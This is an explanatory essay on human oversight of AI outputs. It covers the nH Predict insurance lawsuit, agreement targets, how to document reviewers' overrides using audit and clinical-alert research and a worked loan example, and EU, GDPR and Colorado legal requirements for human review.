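In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law takes precedence over them, but he allowed two contract claims to proceed. Under the insurer's plan documents, "clinical services staff" and "physicians" were to make claim decisions, so the court will consider whether they did, but not whether each patient should have had more care.

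Evidence on the staff targets may now become available. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) of 9 March requires the company to hand over documents dating back to November 2017 on how it evaluates, pays and disciplines care coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations on this type of care. The company must also produce documents about what it designed nH Predict to do and how its internal AI review board oversaw the tool. It does not have to hand over the source code or underlying data. The court did not decide whether the tool determined anyone's coverage.

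That was still unresolved in September 2026. *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026), filed in August, argues that members overpaid for their insurance because they did not get the human review it promised. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed on 4 September, denies the central allegations and notes that the court has not certified the case as a class action, a step that would let the plaintiffs sue on behalf of other members. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) wrote to UnitedHealthcare again in July about its refusals of care after hospital stays.

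### How a target for agreement discourages rejection

Nobody has proved in court that the 1% goal existed or that managers enforced it. But any organisation that wants staff to use its AI system may be tempted to set such a goal, so the effects it would have are worth working out.

For a single patient with a predicted stay of 17 days, 1% is about four hours. Since coverage normally runs in whole days, the goal presumably applied to averages. Suppose a coordinator has 50 patients, each predicted to stay 17 days. Their stays should total 850 days, and the coordinator may go over by 8.5. If one patient gets an infection and needs ten extra days, the coordinator misses the target unless other patients leave early, which gives the coordinator a reason to cut their care short.

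A target also raises the 75% threshold worked out earlier for a reviewer who expects three units of blame for a wrong override and one for wrongly following the AI. Under an agreement target, every override has an extra cost, *t*, even when it is right. If *q* is the probability that the output is wrong, the reviewer will override only when:

*t* + 3(1 − *q*) < *q*, or *q* > (3 + *t*) ÷ 4

If *t* is half a unit, the reviewer overrides only when more than 87.5% sure that the output is wrong. If *t* is one unit, the reviewer won't override even when certain.

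If coordinators meet the target by matching stays to the predictions, the tool will look more accurate than it is. If a patient left on day 17 because the coverage ended, and the developer later adds that stay to the database, the tool will treat the patient as having needed only 17 days.

Targets can have this effect without mentioning agreement. The Senate subcommittee also examined CVS, another large insurer, where a senior employee's goals for 2022 included the rate at which staff passed requests on to doctors. Based on a reply from the employee's boss, the subcommittee concluded that CVS would judge its success at cutting "unnecessary" referrals partly by how often doctors refused the requests they received. By that measure, a doctor's approval would suggest that the referral had been unnecessary.

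There are reasonable arguments for keeping staff close to a model. The bail and hiring studies found that most people who departed from one did worse, and an insurer has good reason to ask why similar patients stay for very different lengths of time. But a target for agreement penalises a nurse who has noticed an infection as much as one who extends stays out of habit. The insurer could instead have doctors review a random sample of long and short stays and judge whether each patient still needed care when the stay ended.

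### Comparing the two cases

At OpenAI, the people deciding on the launch knew about the doubts but gave more weight to the numbers. The remedies are fairly simple: asking the doubters for details, testing for what they describe, and giving someone the power to stop the launch.

If the allegations against UnitedHealth are true, those remedies would do little there. A coordinator who could lose their job for departing from a prediction won't write an objection, however good the form is. There would be few disagreements to escalate, and managers could mistake the silence for trust in the tool. The Senate subcommittee also says that informal pressure on employees is unlikely to show up in computer code or official communications. An organisation in this position has to change how it evaluates and disciplines staff before an objection procedure can be of much use.

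The mistakes also differ in how easily anyone can undo them. OpenAI restored the old model in about a day, but that didn't help people who had already acted on the newer model's advice. A patient who leaves a facility too early may win an appeal months later, but can't get back the weeks of rehabilitation they missed when it would have helped most.

### Why such cases make reviewers look better than they are

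OpenAI's experience on its own doesn't show that companies should listen to their testers, since the public heard about these testers only because the update failed. Suppose testers had vague doubts about 20 updates, the company launched all 20, and two went badly. The company would publish an explanation of the two failures, and readers would see testers who were right both times, although they had been right in only one case out of ten. That record might still justify a delay if the failures were bad enough, but it is much weaker than the published cases suggest.

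Testers' doubts are just as hard to assess when a company acts on them. If OpenAI had held the update back, nobody would know whether the testers had prevented harm or delayed a good product.

The best-known figure about nH Predict, a "90% error rate" often repeated in news stories and social media posts, has the same weakness. Potter explains that it comes from the lawsuit, which alleges that about 90% of appealed refusals were overturned, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Of every 1,000 refusals, about two were appealed and 1.8 were overturned. Nobody reviewed the other 998, so on these figures alone, the share of wrong refusals could be anywhere from 0.18% to 99.98%.

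People are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case, so the success rate would probably be below 90% among people who didn't appeal, though some with strong cases may have been too ill to do so. High success rates aren't unique to nH Predict cases. According to Potter, patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of all refusals by Medicare Advantage insurers in 2023, and more than 80% of those appeals succeeded.

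The two cases are good evidence of how an organisation can go wrong when reviewers have doubts, but not of how often it does. Patients whose coverage ended on the predicted day and who recovered well at home had little reason to appeal or sue, so they don't appear in the lawsuit. To find out how often its testers' doubts come true, OpenAI would have to record every doubt before launch, including those about updates that turn out fine.

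## Writing the record of the disagreement and the decision

A record of doubts is only useful if someone who wasn't there can follow it. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board's *AS 1215* already holds auditors of US public companies to that standard. An experienced auditor with no previous connection to the work must be able to understand from the file what the team did, what evidence it obtained and what it concluded. The file must also show who did the work, who reviewed it and when.

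A year after a reviewer rejects an AI output, a competent colleague from another branch should be able to work out from the file what the reviewer objected to and why the work went on.

### What to write down

| Field | What to write | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Case and model version | Case number, date, model name and version | Finding other cases that the same version handled |
| Output as the reviewer saw it | A saved copy of the screen, with any confidence score and explanation | Judging the reviewer on what they could see |
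| Evidence consulted | Documents opened, calls made and anything relevant that was missing | Checking the reason against its source |
| Reviewer's judgement | Accept, change or reject, and whether the reviewer formed a view before seeing the output | Telling an independent view from a reaction to the AI's |
| Reason for rejection | A code and one specific sentence | Settling this case and fixing the cause |
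| Decision owner | Name, role and time of decision | Knowing who answers for the result |
| Why the work went on | The owner's reply to the objection | Showing that someone weighed it |
| Conditions | Limit, check, person responsible, expiry date and reversing event | Letting someone else enforce them |
| Remaining dissent | What the reviewer still disagrees with, in their own words | Keeping the warning intact |
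| Later outcome | The result, with the date and the name of whoever added it | Learning from similar disagreements |

Software should fill in the case, the model version and the copy of the screen. The record needs that copy as well as any link to the model, because a language model may word its answer differently the next time someone runs it, and the vendor may have replaced that version by then.

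*When Human Review Becomes Audit Theater*, an essay on AI in personnel decisions, proposes a similar list that also includes data the system lacked and the reviewer's authority and training. At the bank, "the model did not receive the correspondence folder" may be the most useful line in the file, because it explains how a model that was working properly arrived at 3%.

Correcting an input can erase the original output. If an analyst enters the lower revenue and reruns the model, the system may replace the 3% with 8%, and anyone who opens the file later will think the model gave 8% from the start. The Central Bank of Bahrain's rule *CA-5.8.39* addresses this problem by requiring banks to monitor cases in which staff altered a model's inputs or excluded variables, as well as those in which they overrode its rating.

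Remaining dissent needs its own field because, after the decision owner replies, the reviewer may accept the answer or drop one objection and keep another. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates nuclear power plants, has a form for employees who disagree with a document awaiting approval. According to NRC, the employee's views go in one section, the supervisor's in another, and the agency's evaluation and final position in a third, so the agency's answer doesn't replace the objection. The closing section of a form from April 2025 notes that the employee "continued to non-concur" (NRC, *Non-Concurrence Process*, 2025).

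The PCAOB has a similar rule for auditors. A team member who disagrees with the final conclusion should document the disagreement, and the team must keep significant information that contradicts that conclusion.

### Reason codes and the three kinds of override

A code lets an organisation group hundreds of rejections without reading each one. Lenders have long used a simple set. OCC's *Credit Scoring Models* (1997), guidance from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises US national banks, divides overrides of a credit score into three kinds:

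- A policy override follows a special rule that management has set for certain applications. The bank might refuse any firm that gets more than half its revenue from one customer, whatever the score.
- An informational override relies on something the model didn't have. OCC's examples are an applicant's large deposits at the bank and sufficient collateral. The departing customer's letter is another.
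- An intuitive override relies on "gut feeling". The reviewer might find the firm's owner evasive on the phone without being able to point to anything wrong.

The codes are useful because each kind of override needs a different response. If policy overrides are common, the bank can build the rule into the software. For an informational override, someone can check the document and ask whether the model should receive such documents in future. With an intuitive override there is nothing to check, so the bank can only get a second reader and see how such cases turn out. The OCC told banks to report all overrides by reason, so that they could see whether staff were following policy and how the loans performed.

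These categories date from a time when the output was a score, which couldn't contain errors such as a misquoted letter. An organisation that uses language models should add a code for outputs that get a fact wrong. Otherwise reviewers will file those errors under "additional information", even though the model had the right information and misread it.

Reviewers may also choose whichever code causes them the least trouble. If "intuition" sends the case to a second reader and "additional information" doesn't, reviewers will start to record hunches as additional information. The bank can prevent most of this by requiring anyone who picks "additional information" to link the document or note the phone call.

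For an overruled rejection, the form needs separate boxes for the reviewer's reason and the decision owner's.

### What clinicians' override reasons reveal

Most of the evidence on whether people give accurate reasons comes from hospitals. When a doctor orders a drug electronically, software may warn of a possible interaction with another drug or a recorded allergy. The doctor can cancel the order or override the warning, often after picking a reason from a list. Most of these alerts follow fixed rules and appear far more often than a bank reviewer's rejections, so doctors have more cause to click through them. But the form is much like the one a bank would use.

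Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, examined 4.2 million overrides at two Saudi hospitals. In 43% of them, the stated reason was "physician approved override", which only repeats that a physician overrode the alert. In another 38%, the doctor chose "no overridden reason selected", so about four in five entries contained no reason. Doctors typed their own text in fewer than 1% of cases, and 68% of those entries were meaningless characters such as "CCCC" or "Gjgfh".

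Even so, two pharmacists who checked 307 of the overrides against patients' files judged 79% of them appropriate. Many of the doctors probably had a good reason but didn't record it. Someone reading only the record could not have told their overrides from the careless ones.

Copied phrases have the same effect. Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026), in *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, studied 101,492 allergy alerts at a hospital in Alabama, where clinicians overrode 98.9% of them. Three stock phrases accounted for 87% of the reasons. The most common was "Interaction noted, will take precautions", which doesn't name a precaution and fits an interaction between two drugs better than an allergy. Physicians told the researchers informally that they often expect a false alarm and pick a meaningless reason, such as the default.

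In 70% of the alerts, the patient had received the same drug before. That would often have been a good reason to override, but it isn't among the nine reasons listed in the study. If a list omits the usual reason for overriding, reviewers will enter false reasons instead.

Two other studies checked whether the stated reasons were true. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (Slight, Seger and colleagues, 2013) compared 496 overrides of drug-interaction alerts with patients' records at primary care practices in Boston. *Determining Inappropriate Medication Alerts from "Inaccurate Warning" Overrides* (2018) looked at overrides by intensive care staff who said the alert was wrong.

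| Stated reason | What the researchers checked | How often it held up |
|---|---|---|
| Will monitor as recommended | Whether anyone ordered the test in time | 43 of 121 (36%) |
| Will adjust dose as recommended | Whether anyone adjusted or monitored the dose as needed | 21 of 35 (60%) |
| Patient has already tolerated combination | Whether the patient had taken both drugs for long enough | 63 of 78 (81%) |
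| Inaccurate warning (allergy) | Whether the override was appropriate | 40 of 48 (83%) |
| Inaccurate warning (dose) | Whether the override was appropriate | 21 of 30 (70%) |
| Inaccurate warning (drug interaction) | Whether the override was appropriate | 0 of 15 |

The Boston figures may be worse than average because Slight and colleagues sampled the 62 clinicians who overrode alerts most often. A difference in standards partly explains the zero for interactions. The researchers counted an override as inappropriate if the drugs posed any risk together, however rare the harm, while the staff may have meant that the risk was small for a closely monitored patient.

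The clinicians' statements about the past were much more reliable than their promises to monitor. A doctor who clicks "will monitor" may intend to order the test but must then remember to do it. Wright, McEvoy and colleagues (2019), in *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records*, found that only one of ten US sites let doctors order any precautions directly from the alert, and only for a few interactions. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, a study of blood-pressure alerts for patients with kidney disease, 89% of overrides still came with a promise such as "will review chart".

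At the bank, "will keep an eye on revenue" is the same kind of promise. People should have to enter it on the form as a condition, not as a reason.

The remaining problem is that reviewers can choose "Other" without explaining why. The clinicians in Boston chose it for 98 of the 496 overrides and left the explanation blank for 80 of those 98. A pharmacist later read the patients' notes and found a possible reason for 70 of the 80. An organisation can't investigate every case that thoroughly, and a possible reason may not be the one the doctor had in mind.

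Long lists of reasons make the record worse, since people faced with too many options may pick one at random. One site in the study by Wright and colleagues offered 100 reasons, and seven of the ten sites offered irrelevant ones, such as "patient is NOT pregnant" for a clash between two drugs. A short list doesn't guarantee that people will give a reason, either. Two sites each offered three reasons and made them optional, and doctors gave one for 82% of overrides at one site and 8% at the other.

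A few specific words can be more useful than any code. For *Cranky comments*, Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues read comments that clinicians typed when overriding alerts at a Boston hospital group. The comments averaged 25 characters, and many were rude. One clinician wrote "He is on beta blocker!" after an alert recommended that the patient start one. The software had put the patient's drug, carvedilol, in a different class and didn't recognise it as a beta blocker. By following up such comments, the researchers found faults or room for improvement in 75 (27%) of the 282 alert rules in use.

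Those clinicians could type as little as they liked, but people who must write something often enter a space or random letters, according to research cited by Wright and colleagues. A bank reviewer who rejects a few outputs a week can reasonably write one sentence for each, but will probably stop if nobody reads them. The Boston group now emails every comment the next day to the team that maintains the alerts.

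### Writing the reason before the outcome is known

Suppose the bank makes the loan, the firm defaults in November, and someone asks the decision owner to explain. Knowing the outcome, the owner may sincerely remember having more doubts, or better reasons, than they had in March. The reviewer may likewise remember a mild worry as a clear warning.

Thokozile Phiri's *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval* (2026), a discussion on a European Commission website, asks whether a hospital could show six months later what a clinician saw when overriding an AI recommendation. Royce Priem, one of the contributors, replies that some facts exist only at the time, such as what was on the screen and whether anyone could still reverse the action. Another contributor, Mototsugu Shiraki, points out that "clinical judgment" can justify almost any outcome afterwards. Their arguments are sound, though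 they offer no data.

Auditing has rules for keeping records. A firm must assemble its final file within 14 days of releasing its report, a limit that PCAOB cut from 45 days, according to the Federal Register (2024). After that, nobody may delete anything, and any added material must include the date, the preparer's name and the reason for adding it. If the file doesn't show that the auditors did some piece of work, PCAOB does not accept a spoken explanation alone as proof that they did.

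The bank's system should save and lock the reviewer's reason at the moment of rejection, and the decision owner's reason before any money goes out. If either later finds a mistake, they add a correction below the original. In an emergency, the owner may have to act first and record the reason afterwards, which is acceptable if the entry is labelled as late.

Timestamps let an auditor reconstruct the order of events. They show, for example, whether the reviewer entered a view before opening the model's output, or whether a manager saved thirty explanations in ten minutes on the last day of the month. The system must generate the times, because people can type any date.

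None of this proves that a reason is honest. A manager who wants to meet a lending target can write a respectable explanation on time and lock it. Software that offers to draft the explanation would make this easier, so reviewers and managers should write it themselves, even if it is short and badly phrased.

### What recording costs

The most direct drawback of keeping a record is the time it takes, which can affect the decision itself. As the emissions experiment suggests, reviewers will probably reject fewer outputs if each rejection means completing ten fields. The person rejecting should therefore have to supply only a code and a sentence. Whoever wants to go ahead despite the objection should do most of the writing, because they are taking the risk.

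Reviewers who expect blame will write defensively, and they have some reason to expect it. *When Human Review Becomes Audit Theater* describes experiments by Nyilasy and colleagues in which 1,801 people judged AI-assisted lending decisions. Participants held a person working with an AI more responsible than a person working with another human, by an average of 10 points on a 100-point scale. A nervous reviewer may write "significant concerns remain" in every file as protection, and then nobody can tell which concerns are significant. Asking "What would change your mind?" helps because it is hard to answer without saying what the concern is.

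A detailed record can also end up in court. Wright and colleagues list protection against malpractice claims among the common reasons for recording overrides, since a note made at the time shows that the doctor knew about the risk and had grounds for accepting it. The same note could help the other side prove that the doctor knew about the risk. Writing less may not be safer, because the objection will usually exist anyway, in an email or in someone's memory, and without a record there may be no evidence of how it was answered. It makes sense to have a lawyer help design the form, but if a lawyer has to approve each entry, reviewers will soon stop writing anything useful.

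Free text raises privacy problems too. Wright and colleagues did not collect doctors' typed comments because earlier work had shown that such comments often contained patients' health information and sometimes passwords. A loan reviewer should link to the customer's letter instead of pasting it, and leave out a remark about the owner's divorce unless it is relevant to the loan. How long to keep the record is partly a legal question, which the next section covers.

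The hardest risk to control is that people may stop objecting if others can trace the objections to them. *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (Government Executive, 2014) describes an internal survey at the agency in which 75% of participants said they had received poor performance reviews after filing formal objections. People with bad experiences may have been more likely to take part, and the figure doesn't show that the objections caused the poor reviews. But colleagues who hear such stories may still conclude that objecting is risky.

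To protect reviewers who object, a bank with three loan reviewers can keep the reviewer's name in the file but limit who sees it, and bar managers from using the number of objections in performance reviews. Anonymous records wouldn't protect them, since everyone would know who wrote what, and would also stop anyone from asking the reviewer a question. Recording a judgement in every case, including approvals, also helps because it makes an objection a routine entry.

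### A short form and a full form

Most rejections don't need ten fields. For a minor case, the software can save the case number, model version, screen, reviewer and time. The reviewer picks a code, writes one line and marks what happened to the output. A complete entry might read: "Fact wrong. Draft letter gives the loan term as 36 months, agreement has 24. Corrected."

The bank should use the full form when the amount is more than reviewers can settle themselves, when it goes ahead despite a reviewer's objection on anything that affects a customer, or when it attaches a condition. A reviewer should also be able to ask for the full form, because a small error is sometimes a sign of a large fault.

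Suppose reviewers reject 30 outputs a month, and five of those cases are serious. If the short form takes one minute and the full form takes 20, using the full form only for the serious cases takes 25 × 1 + 5 × 20 = 125 minutes a month. Using it for all 30 would take 600 minutes, and after a few weeks most entries would probably be copied phrases.

### The loan record, filled in badly and well

Suppose the credit manager's bonus depends on the quarter's lending, so the head of credit risk decides on the $80,000 loan. An analyst reruns the model with the lower revenue and adjusted costs, and the bank lends half the money now. The bank could record those events in either of these ways:

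| Field | Poor record | Good record |
|---|---|---|
| Case and model version | Loan 4471 | Loan 4471, received 2 March 2026. Credit model, version 3.1. |
| Output as the reviewer saw it | Risk 8% | Lend $80,000, default risk 3%. Screen saved 3 March, 10:20. Rerun on 4 March with lower revenue and adjusted costs: 8%, saved separately. |
| Evidence consulted | File reviewed | Accounts, payment history, and customer's letter of 24 February ending all four contracts on 31 May. Model did not receive the letter. Phone call to owner on 4 March: talks with two possible customers, nothing signed. |
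| Reviewer's judgement | Complete | J. Marsh entered "decline" at 10:12, before opening the output, and rejected the output at 10:26. |
| Reason for rejection | Other | Additional information. "The customer behind 60% of revenue leaves on 31 May, and the 3% takes no account of it." |
| Decision owner | Credit | M. Hartley, head of credit risk, 5 March, 15:40. |
| Why the work went on | Risks considered, OK to proceed | "At 8% we'd expect to lose money on the full loan. Paying in two stages limits the loss, and the June and July figures will show whether the firm has replaced the customer." |
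| Conditions | Monitor | $40,000 now, $40,000 held. Monthly revenue reports to T. Lund (deputy P. Shah). Approval for the second payment lapses on 31 August unless renewed. Cancel it if any month's revenue is over 30% below last year's or a report is over ten days late. |
| Remaining dissent | (blank) | "I'd still decline. Talks aren't contracts, and the first $40,000 goes out before any report can warn us. A signed contract would change my mind." |
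| Later outcome | Performing | Added by T. Lund, 31 August: one new customer signed in May. Revenue down 24% in June and 19% in July. M. Hartley approved the second payment. Loan not yet repaid. |

The model first put the risk at 3%, and the reviewer rejected that estimate. But an auditor with only the poor record would conclude that the model put the risk at 8%, that the reviewer had no objection and that someone in the credit department approved the loan. The auditor would credit the model with the reviewer's warning and count the case as an agreement between them. The auditor also couldn't tell from the word "monitor" whether anyone did what the bank intended.

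With the good record, the auditor can open the letter and confirm in a minute that it ends all four contracts. The times show that the reviewer reached a view without the model's help. After reading the note about the missing letter, the auditor could search the same afternoon for similar loans, because version 3.1 may have scored other firms whose correspondence contained bad news.

The good record also lets the auditor criticise Hartley's reasoning. Hartley's plan depends on the monthly reports exposing most failing firms before the second payment, and the file contains no evidence that they do. Marsh was right that the first $40,000 would go out before any report arrived, and Hartley's reply doesn't address that. The new customer may have saved the loan, but it had not signed when Hartley decided, so the auditor should judge both Hartley and Marsh on what they knew on 5 March.

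## What the law requires an organisation to show

The full form for the $80,000 loan is more detailed than any of the laws below requires. These laws set fairly strict standards for reviewers, who need training and the power to depart from the AI output, but they contain very little about recording a disagreement.

Which laws apply depends mostly on who is affected. The EU's AI Act, its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and Colorado's new AI law protect individual people, so a loan to a company mostly falls outside them. A sole trader, or an owner who personally guarantees the loan, is a harder case. International bank capital rules cover business loans too. Suppose, then, that the bank also uses AI to score applicants for personal loans and to rank job applicants, and has branches in the EU and Colorado.

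### The EU AI Act

Annex III of the AI Act lists high-risk uses of AI, including judging a person's creditworthiness, selecting job applicants and deciding who gets public benefits. The duties for these systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that year postponed them to 2 December 2027.

Article 14 deals with design. The company that develops the system must build it so that the people overseeing it can do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

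- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system and bring it safely to a halt

Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. A bank that disciplines anyone who presses the "override" button would find it hard to argue that its reviewers have authority. The Polish job centres where managers banned overrides would have the same difficulty.

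The provision on automation bias is the weakest of the five. A developer could probably satisfy it with an on-screen warning, and the experiment described earlier suggests that such a warning would achieve little.

Neither article covers what should happen when a reviewer rejects an output and a manager wants to use it anyway. On a strict reading, a reviewer can't "decide" to disregard an output if a manager can overrule them. But the Act doesn't require every objection to succeed, and an organisation can assign oversight to more than one person. The bank could name and train both the reviewer and the decision owner as overseers. If the decision owner then overruled the reviewer, someone with the required competence and authority would still have made the decision. No court can have ruled on this yet, because the duties don't apply until December 2027.

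The Act does settle the matter for one technology, the remote identification of people from their faces or other physical features. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it, so one reviewer's rejection is enough to block it. Governments can relax the two-person rule for police, border, migration and asylum work if they consider it disproportionate.

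Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically. The logs must help people identify risks, monitor the system after its sale and supervise it in use. Overrides aren't on the list of events to record. A log could show that the system produced a score at 10:20 but not that a reviewer rejected it at 10:26 in a different program. For remote identification, the log must name the people who verified the match, but it needn't include their doubts.

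Organisations must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period. Banks keep them with the documents that financial services law already requires. Six months is short for lending, because if a borrower defaults in the ninth month, the logs that show what the reviewer saw may already have been deleted. The EDPS checklist described earlier, which covers every override, is a better guide than the Act.

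Other parts of the Act give organisations an indirect reason to record rejections. Under Article 26, an organisation must suspend a system and tell the developer and the authorities if it has reason to think that using the system as instructed endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights. Suppose six reviewers in different branches of a bank each reject a score because the model marks down people returning from parental leave. Unless someone collects their reasons, the bank won't know it has evidence that the system may endanger people's rights.

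Article 86 gives people affected by many high-risk decisions the right to an explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. A bank can't provide that explanation if it recorded only that it declined the application.

### When a human reviewer doesn't count under the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR, which has applied since 25 May 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must still let the person give their view, contest the decision and have a human intervene.

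Under 2018 guidelines from European data protection authorities, human involvement stops a decision from being "solely" automated only if it is more than a token gesture. The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data, so an organisation cannot simply put someone at the end of an automated process and call the decision human. The authorities also expect organisations to record how far people are involved, and at what stage, in the risk assessment they carry out before using such a system. That record describes the process in general and does not cover what a reviewer thought of a particular case.

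Two sets of court rulings show how judges apply the test. In the SCHUFA case, a German bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a score from SCHUFA, a credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the bank made the decision. According to the German court that heard the case, a poor score almost always led the bank to refuse. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant would have had nobody to ask for an explanation, because the bank didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA said it had made no decision.

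Under the ruling, the reviewer's actual influence matters more than their job title. If the bank's staff refuse 99 of every 100 applicants below a certain score, a court will want to know what they did besides read the score. A low override rate doesn't prove that they did nothing else, because the score may be good and the staff may have checked it properly each time. But the bank would need evidence of those checks.

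Uber deactivated the accounts of several drivers after its software flagged possible fraud. It said that a specialist team had investigated and that at least two employees had to agree to a deactivation. A district court accepted this in 2021, but in April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that, for some of the drivers, the human involvement was little more than symbolic. Uber hadn't shown what qualifications and knowledge the employees had, and the drivers had no chance to talk to them.

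Uber lost on this point because it couldn't show that its investigators had made a difference, though they may well have been careful. A note such as "phoned the driver, who explained the two cancelled trips" would have been hard to call symbolic. A second signature adds little if both people look at the same flag on the same screen.

Organisations may also have to explain their decisions. In a case decided in February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court of Justice ruled that such a customer is entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A general description of the model is not enough if an analyst changed an input in that customer's case.

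The wording of Article 22 may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed clarifying that a fully automated decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made it. That would make it easier to leave people out, so an organisation should check the current text before relying on this exception. The UK has already replaced its version. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 writes the courts' distinction into statute by defining a decision as solely automated if it involves no "meaningful human involvement".

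### Colorado's presumption that the score mattered

An organisation can avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by showing that a person really made the decision. In Colorado, an organisation has duties if an AI output influenced the decision, even if a person made it.

The law is the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, approved on 14 May 2026. It takes effect for decisions made on or after 1 January 2027. It covers education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential public services. An output "materially influences" a decision if it is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people.

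The law has broad exemptions. It doesn't cover a tool that only summarises or organises a file for a human reader, as long as the tool produces no score, recommendation or similar inference that influences the outcome. Most of the law also doesn't apply to organisations covered by the federal health privacy act, including health insurers, except when they act as employers. It therefore probably wouldn't apply to a coverage dispute like the one over UnitedHealth's nH Predict.

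On 19 November 2026 Colorado's attorney general adopted rules that make the law considerably stricter in practice. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026) quotes the adopted text, under which an output counts as an influence by default if it ranks, scores, classifies or recommends a person and the organisation reviews it before or during the decision. If a recruiter at the bank sees an applicant's score, the state assumes the score influenced the decision.

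California's rules take effect on the same day. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), they apply only where a business uses the output to make a significant decision without human involvement. A reviewer counts as involved if they know how to interpret and use the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision. So California's rules don't cover the tool if a recruiter with the authority to decide understands the score and weighs it along with the rest of the application. In Colorado, by contrast, the law covers the tool if the recruiter merely sees the score, until the employer shows otherwise.

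Before the attorney general adopted Colorado's rules, the US Chamber of Commerce argued that the presumption in the October draft should be narrowed to match the statute (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). The Chamber has a point, since the statute requires an output to affect the outcome, and a manager can look at a score and ignore it. But only the employer can know what the manager did. A rejected applicant cannot prove that a score affected the outcome, so it seems reasonable to ask the employer for the evidence.

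### How an organisation can rebut the presumption

According to Staney, the rules list several kinds of evidence that the output did not materially influence the decision:

- The person deciding independently reviewed substantial information other than the output.
- They had the time reasonably necessary for that review.
- They had the authority to carry it out.
- They had expertise in the subject.
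- The organisation "made a decision that was not consistent with the ADMT output". (ADMT stands for automated decision-making technology.)

In an example from the rules, a hiring manager looks at work samples, interviews every candidate and sees each one's AI score. The presumption applies because the manager saw the score, but the manager can probably rebut it with evidence of the review. A manager who hires the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else has no such evidence. Staney also quotes a warning from the law firm Fisher Phillips that merely saying a human made the final decision does not rebut the presumption.

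The example is more favourable to employers than most real hiring would be. Suppose 200 people apply for a job at the bank, the AI system ranks them and the manager interviews the top ten. The manager will have plenty of evidence about those ten, but probably nobody looked at anything except the rank for the other 190, so the rebuttal fails for nearly everyone the bank rejected. Reading those 190 applications at three minutes each would take nine and a half hours, and the bank bought the tool to avoid roughly that work.

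Timestamps could help or hurt the bank. If its system shows that a manager dealt with 190 people in 20 minutes, the bank can't plausibly claim an independent review. But if the manager spent 25 minutes on one applicant's work samples before opening the score, the times support the manager's account.

Having managers record a judgement before they see the output therefore has a legal use, even if it doesn't help them catch errors, because it provides evidence of what they thought without the output. It doesn't necessarily avoid the presumption, since a manager who then sees the output and can still change their mind has reviewed it "during" the decision.

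Staney points out that the presumption determines only whether the tool falls under the law, not whether anyone discriminated. An employer that rebuts it does not have to notify people or offer them a review. But the employer has to decide whether to send a notice within 30 days, long before the attorney general might examine its evidence. If it sends none and the rebuttal later fails, it has broken the law in every case where it owed a notice. Unless the evidence is strong, it is probably cheaper to send the notices.

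### Notices, reviews and records in Colorado

Colorado's law requires a general notice before an AI tool is used, which can be a prominent public one. It doesn't require a person to check every output before use. People have further rights if a decision goes against them. Within 30 days, the organisation must describe the decision in plain language and explain what part the tool played. It must also tell the person how to find out more, correct wrong personal data and ask for a human review. A lender can use the notice that federal credit law already requires, provided it also contains what Colorado's law requires.

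According to Staney, the adopted rules give an organisation 15 days to answer a request for more information, 10 days to confirm a request for human review and 45 days to complete the review. Suppose the bank rejects a job applicant on 1 February 2027. Counting calendar days, it must send the explanation by 3 March. If the applicant asks for a review on 10 March, the bank must confirm the request by 20 March and complete the review by 24 April.

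The statute requires the reviewer to have authority to approve, modify or override the decision, and training in how to conduct the review. The reviewer must consider the relevant primary evidence available and must not "default to the system output". They also need enough information to understand the tool's purpose and limitations, the kinds of data it uses and the main factors behind the output under review. The developer need not reveal source code or trade secrets for that purpose.

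Under the rules, AI "may not assist" in the review. A bank whose staff normally work from an AI summary of the application must therefore have someone read the application itself. Otherwise, a summary that leaves out a qualification would mislead the second reviewer as it did the first.

The right to a review applies only "to the extent commercially reasonable", which could become a large loophole. If 5% of the 190 rejected applicants ask for a review, the bank has nine or ten to carry out. It could hardly argue that so few reviews would be commercially unreasonable, though a small firm with thousands of applicants might have a better case.

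For at least three years after each decision, the organisation must keep the records reasonably necessary to show that it complied. The statute's examples are version numbers, logs of changes to the tool and documents about steps taken to reduce problems, where these apply. The law firm Littler's *Colorado Amends Its Artificial Intelligence Law* adds that the notice given to applicants, and proof of how they received it, would most likely be relevant too. Although none of these is a record of disagreement, an employer that hopes to rebut the presumption needs the reviewer's own notes, and it makes sense to keep them just as long.

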